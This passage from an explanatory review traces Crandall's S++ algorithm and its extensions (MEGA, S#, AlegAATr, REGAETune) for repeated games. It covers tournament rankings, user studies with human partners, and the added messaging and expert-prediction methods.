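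Crandall then dropped the assumption that players know each other's payoffs. He added normally distributed errors to each player's estimates of its associate's payoffs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in one tournament and 0.30 in another, which are large errors when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The average payoffs of Bully, Godfather and both Manipulators fell substantially. Those of S++ and EEE++ fell only a little, remaining the highest in the early rounds and still level with M-Qubed's at the end.

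Both Manipulator and S++ compute strategies in advance and then learn from experience, so Crandall had to explain why errors harmed only one of them. He points to two differences:

- Manipulator computes one leader strategy, while S++ computes many. If a wrong estimate spoils one of the targets, S++ has others.
- Manipulator tries its strategies in a fixed order and gives the first one 150 rounds. S++ keeps several candidates open and can return to any that still qualifies.

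A third reason follows from the design of S++, which adjusts its aspiration level and evaluates its current expert using the payoffs it has received. Those payoffs were correct, because the errors affected only a player's estimate of the other side's payoffs. A leader built on a false estimate may offer a deal that the associate has no reason to accept, but S++ can detect that the expected payoff has not arrived and switch to another expert.

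### Twenty-five algorithms in 144 kinds of game

The largest comparison is in the 2018 journal version of *Cooperating with Machines*. Crandall and colleagues ran 25 algorithms from economics, evolutionary biology and computer science in every kind of two-player, two-action game in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. The two players can rank the outcomes in 24 × 24 = 576 ways, but many of these are the same game with the actions relabelled, which leaves 144 distinct games. Each game lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds.

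The researchers ranked the algorithms by six measures. These included the average payoff across all games and partners, the share of partners against which an algorithm earned more than any other, and the algorithm's lowest relative score, which shows how well it limits its losses.

The other three measures tested how an algorithm fares as the mix of algorithms around it changes. One was the replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary biology. It starts with a population that contains all the algorithms. In each generation, those that earn more than the population average against the current mix gain a larger share, and the others shrink. An algorithm that relies on exploiting weak partners may grow at first and then decline as those partners disappear. The researchers ran this process for 10,000 generations and recorded each algorithm's share of the population. The last two measures were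 elimination tournaments, which remove the less successful algorithms, so survivors increasingly have to do well against other strong players.

Six measures at three game lengths give each algorithm 18 ranks. The table shows a selection.

| Algorithm | Mean rank | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Manipulator | 3.7 | 2 | 8 |
| Bully | 4.8 | 1 | 20 |
| S++ with simple experts | 6.1 | 2 | 10 |
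| S | 6.4 | 3 | 10 |
| EEE | 9.1 | 2 | 14 |
| M-Qubed | 13.2 | 3 | 21 |
| Godfather | 15.3 | 8 | 23 |
| Exp3 | 17.2 | 6 | 25 |
| Random play | 24.4 | 23 | 25 |

S++ ranked first 15 times and second three times. Bully tied with S++ for the highest average payoff in the longest games but ranked 20th in those games for worst-case performance. Bully does very well against partners that give in but badly against others. Three algorithms designed to minimise regret (Exp3, GIGA-WoLF and WMA) had mean ranks between 17 and 20.

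The table suggests that S++ owes its success to both its selection method and its experts. S, which lacks the pruning step and the overrides, had a mean rank of 6.4. The version of S++ that keeps the selection method but has only simple experts had a mean rank of 6.1. Both ranked about five places below the full S++. Simple experts also hurt EEE, whose mean rank fell from 9.1 to 15.7. Good experts were not enough by themselves, since Exp3 had them and still ranked low.

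Crandall and colleagues use the game Chicken to illustrate the effect of pruning. Against MBRL-2, a reinforcement learner that models its partner, S++ soon settled on experts that hold out for the larger share, and MBRL-2 learned to yield. S did not learn to hold out consistently. Against Bully, S++ itself learned to yield.

The ranks do not show how far apart the algorithms were, and they depend on the competitors and games chosen. Godfather was at the top over the first 100 rounds of the 2014 tournament, but in 2018, with different games and many more partners, it was 11th in average payoff in 100-round games. S++ did well in both. Crandall and his colleagues also chose and implemented the competitors and ran the games. S++ was the most consistent of the algorithms they selected from the literature of that time, in small games with known payoffs.

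### Playing with people

Few learning algorithms of the time were fast enough to test with people. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) simulated eight algorithms playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. Only S++ reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. Two others settled on mutual defection in that time, and the remaining five were still earning about as much as random play.

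The researchers then recruited 58 people from a university campus, nearly all of them graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Each person played four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Shapley's Game and Chaos, a three-action game that the researchers designed so the right move would not be obvious. Each participant played one game with another person, one with S++, one with a reinforcement learner similar to BR1 and one with an agent in the style of tit-for-tat. Participants could see both players' payoffs but did not know who or what their associate was. Games lasted 50 to 57 rounds, and participants earned between $5 and $15 depending on their payoffs.

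When paired with people, S++ earned about as much overall as people did, and the reinforcement learner earned less. When paired with S++, a second copy of S++ earned more on average than people did in all four games. Two copies of S++ also earned more overall than two people did. The S++ pairs' payoffs rose as the game went on, while the human pairs' payoffs did not rise consistently.

Chicken was the exception in self-play. Each copy of S++ began by trying to bully the other, and when both stood firm, both earned nothing. They learned to yield to each other for 0.84 each, but sometimes only after round 50. The aspiration level accounts for the delay. With the settings from Crandall's 2014 paper, it starts at 1 in Chicken, and the leader that offers mutual yielding cannot qualify until the level falls to 0.84. That takes 18 rounds if the player earns nothing and 39 if it averages 0.5. Both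 copies must then settle on compatible experts. The high starting level protects S++ from accepting too little, but it slows agreement here because both copies start with it.

The comparison with people uses a small sample of 58 participants, who form only 29 human pairs, or about seven per game if the researchers spread them evenly. The paper gives standard errors but no significance tests. Its authors also caution that four games are few and that people's play depends heavily on the framing of the game and the time available.

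The result in the 2018 paper looks much less favourable. Crandall and colleagues report that S++ and its human partners played the mutually cooperative solution, by which they mean the Nash bargaining solution, in fewer than 30% of rounds. They conclude that S++ "does not consistently forge cooperative relationships with people".

The two papers very probably describe the same experiment. They share several authors, and in both, people played other people, S++ and a model-based reinforcement learner in four games of at least 50 rounds. This is an inference, because the main text of the 2018 paper does not name the games or give the number of participants.

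The two accounts are compatible. The 2014 paper compares the payoffs of S++ with those of people, while the 2018 paper counts how often both sides cooperated. In the 2017 preprint, Crandall and colleagues wrote that S++ cooperated with people as often as people cooperated with each other in the same studies. S++ could match people because people did poorly with one another, which made human performance a low standard. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a pair that cooperated in 30% of rounds and defected in the rest would average 0.32 each, just over half of the 0.60 available to them.

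*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020) gives a similar assessment based on later work with S#, which is identical to S++ when it cannot send messages. The paper describes the silent algorithm as often failing to establish cooperation with people but doing substantially better with machines like itself.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues ran a larger experiment for *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), in which 698 people recruited online played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either S++ or another person. The participants cooperated 46% of the time with S++ and 41% of the time with people. Cooperation between people declined over the game, while cooperation with S++ stayed about constant. These percentages count only the participants' own choices, so they are not comparable with the figure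 of under 30%, which is the share of rounds in which both players cooperated.

The researchers also told some participants the truth about their partner and misled the others. People cooperated less with a partner they believed to be a machine, whether or not it was one. The drop was about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the advantage of S++. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the machine as a human, but this made essentially no difference. The drop may not occur with every machine. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports that people cooperated with language-model agents that acted fairly about as much as with other people, even when they knew their partner was a machine. But in that study the agents exchanged messages with the participants, and the participants met a new partner in every round.

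The 2019 experiment also tracked the aspiration level of S++ during play. In this version, it started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation in that game. It fell steadily when the partner was a person, and fell further when the person knew they were playing a machine. It stayed much higher in 50 simulated games between two copies of S++. A lower level lets S++ use experts that aim for less than mutual cooperation, so each defection by a human partner made S++ less likely to try to cooperate again.

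## Extending S++ to multi-step games and to conversation

In the games described so far, each player makes one move per round. Many real interactions involve a series of decisions, and a player can cooperate in some of them and cheat in others. Crandall first gave S++ a way to compute experts for such games. He and his colleagues then added messages, because S++ still cooperated with people too rarely.

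### Games with many moves per round

*Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall 2014, presented at a conference in 2015) extends S++ to repeated stochastic games, in which each round is a sequence of stages. At each stage, each player chooses an action and receives a payoff, and the game moves to another stage, sometimes by chance, until the round ends. Both players know the payoffs and the probabilities of moving between stages.

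His main example is a small power grid that two players share. Each round is one day, and each player has ten tasks that use electricity at set times. Player 2's most valuable task is worth 22.2 points, but there is enough power for it only if Player 1 delays one of its own tasks until later in the morning. Player 1's most valuable task is worth 20.2 points and is possible only if Player 2 gives up a task worth 5.7. If the players try to use more power than is available, a blackout drains their stored electricity, and each player who was trying to run a task loses two points.

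This game has 2,033 stages. With just two actions at each stage, a player would have about 10⁶¹² fixed plans for a single day, not counting plans that depend on earlier days. Crandall tried two learning algorithms that ignored earlier days. In self-play, both settled into a pattern in which neither player ran its most valuable task.

Crandall's method, MEGA (from "meta-gaming"), avoids searching through all these plans. Before the first round, it computes at most 13 experts, each specifying what to do at every stage. An expert algorithm such as S++ then chooses one expert at the start of each round and follows it until the round ends, so the player only has to learn which expert earns the highest payoff.

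### Finding compromises by weighting payoffs

Leaders and followers need target solutions to aim at. In a game with one move per round, S++ can list every short pattern of joint play, but a multi-step game has far too many. MEGA instead computes what a single planner would do if it controlled both players and maximised a weighted sum of their payoffs:

$$y^{\omega} = \omega\, r + (1-\omega)\, r_{-}.$$

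Here r is the player's payoff, $r_{-}$ is the associate's, and the weight ω lies between 0 and 1. Solving this planning problem for several weights gives several compromises, some better for the player and some better for the associate.

Crandall and colleagues illustrate the method with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The table gives the weighted sums for three weights. As before, the player's move comes first.

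| Weight ω | CC | DC | CD | DD | Payoffs of the best joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 | (0, 5) |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | (3, 3) |
| 0.9 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (5, 0) |

Mutual cooperation has the highest weighted sum for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Mutual defection never has the highest sum, because mutual cooperation is better for both players. MEGA also considers alternating between two of these solutions from round to round, which adds average payoffs of (4, 1.5), (1.5, 4) and (2.5, 2.5).

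The same calculation works in the power-grid game. A weight of 0.1 gives payoffs of (11.3, 40.0), and a weight of 0.3 gives (36.8, 32.7). Alternating between the two gives average payoffs of (24.05, 36.35).

MEGA keeps up to five solutions as targets. One is the egalitarian solution, the most even-handed of the candidates. Two others give one player as much as possible while leaving the other at least its maximin value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the payoffs of these three are (3, 3), (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 4). The last two targets are the candidates whose payoffs differ most from those already chosen. Each target gets a leader and a follower.

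Leaders in these games are more forgiving than the ones S++ builds for single-move games. They punish a departure only if it substantially lowers their own payoff. Crandall made this change because a player often cannot be sure what its associate earned, and because chance can make a compliant move look like a departure. He also added an expert called Bouncer, which tries to keep the two players' payoffs as equal as possible, however much this lowers its own payoff. Bouncer is meant for associates that remember too little to connect a punishment with the move that provoked it. It tries to make profitable departures unprofitable before they happen.

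According to Crandall, this small set of experts retains important properties of the full game. The maximin expert still guarantees the maximin value. Another expert eventually learns a best response to any associate whose behaviour depends only on the current stage, provided the expert explores enough. Each leader forms a Nash equilibrium with an associate that leads towards the same target. These results show that good experts are available, but not that S++ will choose them. The equilibrium result also assumes stricter punishment than the leaders use in practice, since they may not punish a departure that benefits the associate without hurting the leader.

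### Results in three multi-step games

Crandall ran ten algorithms against one another for 500 rounds in three games: the power-grid game, a multi-step Prisoner's Dilemma and the Block Game. In the Block Game, two players take turns picking from nine numbered blocks until each has three. A set is valid if its blocks all share a colour, all share a shape, or all differ in both. A valid set earns the sum of its numbers, and an invalid set loses a quarter of that sum. Players who think only about the current round get 18 each. They average 25 each if they alternate from round to round in collecting all the squares, which gives one player 40 and the other 10.

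| Algorithm | Power grid | Prisoner's Dilemma | Block Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ with MEGA's experts | 24.43 | 11.90 | 23.21 |
| CFR | 21.19 | 9.75 | 20.83 |
| FolkEgal | 19.35 | 10.07 | 15.98 |
| Exp3 with MEGA's experts | 19.35 | 9.63 | 17.68 |

S++ had the highest average payoff in all three games, but CFR, a regret-minimising method best known from poker programs, led in each game for the first 50 rounds. Crandall explains that CFR reaches short-sighted solutions easily, while the compromises S++ looks for take longer to establish but yield higher payoffs. S++'s earlier games with people lasted about 50 rounds, so this early weakness matters when it plays with human partners.

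FolkEgal is a leader that always offers the egalitarian solution and never learns. It did slightly better than S++ in self-play (33.3 to 32.2 in the power-grid game) because two copies agree from the start. But against the five weakest algorithms in that game, it averaged only 12.8, while S++ averaged 20.9.

As in the single-move games, Exp3 did poorly even with good experts. In the power-grid game, it was still spreading its choices across all the experts after 500 rounds. S++ mostly used two of them, a reinforcement learner and the egalitarian leader.

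### S#: adding messages

S++ did no better with people in multi-step games than in simple ones. Crandall and colleagues suspected it lacked something people rely on. Earlier research had found that people cooperate more in repeated games when they can exchange cheap talk, which is non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The researchers therefore let both players send messages at the start of each round. Each player saw the other's messages only after sending its own.

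Most learning algorithms' plans are hard to put into words because their behaviour comes from large tables or networks of numbers. S++, by contrast, follows one expert at a time, and a designer can describe each expert in a sentence. A program can therefore generate messages from the expert's current state, and the only game-specific information it needs is the names of the moves.

S# does this with a state machine for each expert, a set of rules that link each event in the game to a next state and messages. The rules for a leader that offers one fixed joint action are roughly as follows.

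| Event | Message from S# |
|---|---|
| The leader makes its offer | A proposal, with a threat to punish departures |
| The associate plays its part | Praise |
| The associate departs from the offer | A complaint |
| The associate has gained from departing | A warning that punishment will follow |
| The punishment continues | Pleasure at the associate's losses |
| The punishment ends | Forgiveness, then a renewed proposal |

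The preprint by Crandall and colleagues lists 19 kinds of message, and people could choose only from the same list. Examples include "Sweet. We are getting rich!" and "You will pay for that!", both quoted in *Let's make a deal*, a news article from Brigham Young University, where Crandall had become a professor. In single-move games, S# proposes exact moves. In games with many moves per round, it uses general descriptions such as "Let's cooperate" and leaves the other player to work out the details.

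S# also uses the associate's proposals when it chooses an expert. To enter the reduced set, an expert must now fit the latest proposal as well as having a potential ρ that meets the aspiration level α:

$$E(t) = \{\, e_j \in E_{\text{cong}}(t) : \rho_j(t) \ge \alpha(t) \,\}.$$

Here $E_{\text{cong}}(t)$ is the set of experts whose target matches the proposal. If no expert meets both conditions, S# ignores the proposal and forms the reduced set as S++ does.

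Suppose the aspiration level is 2.8 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, and the associate proposes mutual cooperation. Experts that aim for (3, 3) have a potential of 3, so S# chooses only among them and drops any that aim for (4, 1.5). If the associate proposed (1.5, 4) instead, the matching experts would have potentials below 2.8, so the proposal would have no effect. Proposing mutual cooperation would also have no effect if the aspiration level were still 3.5. A proposal helps S# choose faster among experts that already meet the aspiration level, but it does not lower that level.

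Both additions create ways to exploit S#. A player that honestly announces its plans makes itself predictable, so S# stops sending messages when its associate repeatedly ignores its proposals. The researchers note that people also use silence to show displeasure. An associate could also propose mutual cooperation in every round and then defect, and S# would keep accepting whenever its aspiration level was 3 or lower. The more often an associate breaks its own proposals, therefore, the less often S# considers them.

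### The user studies

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies in which 220 people played 472 repeated games. In the last one, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Alternator Game. They played through a computer that hid whether their partner was a person or S#, and only some could exchange messages.

Without messages, S# is the same as S++, and neither human pairs nor human–S# pairs cooperated often. With messages, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation doubled for both kinds of pair. S# pairs with messages cooperated far more consistently than either. Even without messages, S# pairs cooperated about as often as the other two kinds of pair did with messages. Messages helped partly because pairs reached their first two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation sooner.

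S# sent significantly more hateful and threatening messages than people did, while people sent more praise. Yet participants rated its intelligence, the clarity of its intentions and the usefulness of its messages about as highly as those of human partners, and they judged it to be human about as often. None of these differences in ratings and judgments was significant, although a study of this size could miss small ones.

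The final study added sending messages and using the partner's messages at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed with people. An earlier study tested S#-, a version that sent messages but ignored its partner's, in the Block Game. S#- earned substantially more with human partners when it sent messages than when it didn't, so sending them can help on its own. The paper's evidence that the approach works with people in multi-step games also comes from this study, so it applies to S#- rather than the full S#.

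### Loyalty and kept promises

Crandall and colleagues point to two differences to explain why two copies of S# did so much better than two people. Many people stopped cooperating after two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation, but S# rarely did. Stopping almost always lowered the person's own payoff. Many participants also broke promises made in their messages, while S# usually kept its promises because it derives its messages from the current expert's planned moves.

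The loyalty comes from how S++ selects experts. When both players cooperate steadily, the aspiration level moves towards the payoff from cooperating, so S# is unlikely to switch experts.

The researchers then estimated that human pairs would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# if the humans had been as loyal and honest as S#. The estimate helps explain why human pairs cooperated less, but it assumes that nothing else about their behavior would change. In reality, people might trust a partner who always kept promises, or they might exploit one.

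In BYU's article, Crandall described the result in moral terms. He said that two honest and loyal people would have done as well as two machines, but that "about half of the humans lied at some point". The algorithm, he said, "is learning that moral characteristics are good". That claim goes further than the evidence. He also said that the programmers built the honesty in, and S# learns to maintain cooperation because cooperation meets its payoff target. Some of the humans' broken promises may have been changes of mind rather than lies. The article overstates another finding. It reports that messages doubled cooperation in every pairing, but the paper reports a doubling only for pairs that included a person.

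The human studies covered only five games. All had two players who knew the payoffs, which stayed the same from round to round. Crandall and colleagues chose the games to represent different types and expected the results to generalise, but they left larger groups and hidden information for future work.

Because the messages came from a fixed list, S# also never had to interpret an ambiguous sentence. People can now converse freely with a machine partner. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied such conversations in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. People cooperated with it at high rates, but their conversations contained more explicit commitments to a strategy and fewer emotional and social messages than conversations between people.

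### Predicting which expert will work

When choosing among experts, S++ judges an untried one by its potential, which is an optimistic figure. *AlegAATr the Bandit* (Pedersen and Crandall, 2023) replaces this figure with a prediction of what the expert will earn against the current associate.

Every expert relies on assumptions. For example, a leader that offers the Nash bargaining solution relies on its associate being willing to cooperate and returning to cooperation after being punished. AlegAATr runs small programs called checkers that score how well such assumptions hold, usually from 0 to 1. The score for "punishment works" starts at 1. It halves after each punishment, then rises by 0.5 if the associate cooperates in the next round, so two failed punishments in a row lower it from 1 to 0.25.

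AlegAATr then multiplies the payoff an expert is designed to earn by a correction based on the scores of all the checkers. If a leader is designed to earn 60 points a round and the correction is 0.5, the predicted payoff is 30. The simplest version follows whichever expert has the highest prediction. It learns the corrections before the game by simulating each expert against many kinds of associate. In the more careful of two versions, this took 360 simulated games per expert for each game. S++ needs no such training, only a description of the game.

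The predictions can change much faster than an aspiration level. In one 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the associate defected for ten rounds and then switched to a cooperative strategy. AlegAATr began cooperating almost immediately. But it is less loyal than S#. In a game between two copies of AlegAATr, one copy cooperated for several rounds, then predicted that it could bully its partner and defected. It resumed cooperating when the partner retaliated.

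Pedersen and Crandall compared AlegAATr with S++. In the first experiment, AlegAATr, S++ and two other algorithms played against one another and against copies of themselves in 20-round versions of Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Block Game. AlegAATr earned significantly more than S++ overall (p = 0.004).

The second experiment used a simpler version of AlegAATr in five games of 50 rounds. The table shows how much more it earned than S++ on a normalised scale, and all four differences are statistically significant.

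| Associates | AlegAATr's lead over S++ |
|---|---|
| Fixed strategies used in AlegAATr's training | 0.20 |
| Other non-learning strategies | 0.09 |
| Self-play | 0.14 |
| Three other learning algorithms, including S++ | 0.03 |

AlegAATr's lead was largest against the associates it had trained with, so part of its advantage probably comes from that training. Its lead was small against learning algorithms, which are harder to anticipate.

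AlegAATr's advantage over S++ did not clearly carry over to games with people either. Thirty-three participants each played eight 20-round Block Games, two with each of the four algorithms. AlegAATr earned slightly more than S++ on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.512).

AlegAATr's main drawback is that a designer has to identify the assumptions and write checkers for every new game. In *Automated Feature Engineering for Contextual Bandits via AATention Transfer Learning* (2025), Pedersen and Crandall tried to automate this with a neural network. The network takes short descriptions of the expert and the game, along with the current state of play, and produces the scores itself. After training on a single game about popularity in a group, it did about as well as the handmade checkers in four of five new settings. It did much worse in Chicken, even after the researchers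 added Chicken to its training. The best form of cooperation in their version of Chicken is to take turns yielding, which the network often failed to support.

In *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems* (2026), Pedersen and Crandall trained neural networks to choose the experts. With a standard training method, in which the network mostly repeats what has worked and occasionally tries something else, the networks hardly adapted. In one test game, three hunters choose between catching a hare alone and catching a more valuable stag together. Of 90 networks trained with the standard method, 41 always went for the hare and 49 always went for the stag, whatever the other hunters did.

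The researchers' alternative, REGAETune, separates the two activities. The network first learns from experts chosen entirely at random, then chooses the experts it predicts will do best and learns from the results. The researchers scored each player by the worse of its results with cooperative and uncooperative associates, with scores near 1 being good. REGAETune raised the average score from 0.188 to 0.418. AlegAATr, which uses a much simpler method of prediction, scored 0.413 with the same training procedure. S++ appeared only as a test opponent in the 2025 experiments and only as a training partner in the 2026 experiments, so neither paper compares the newer methods' performance with that of S++.
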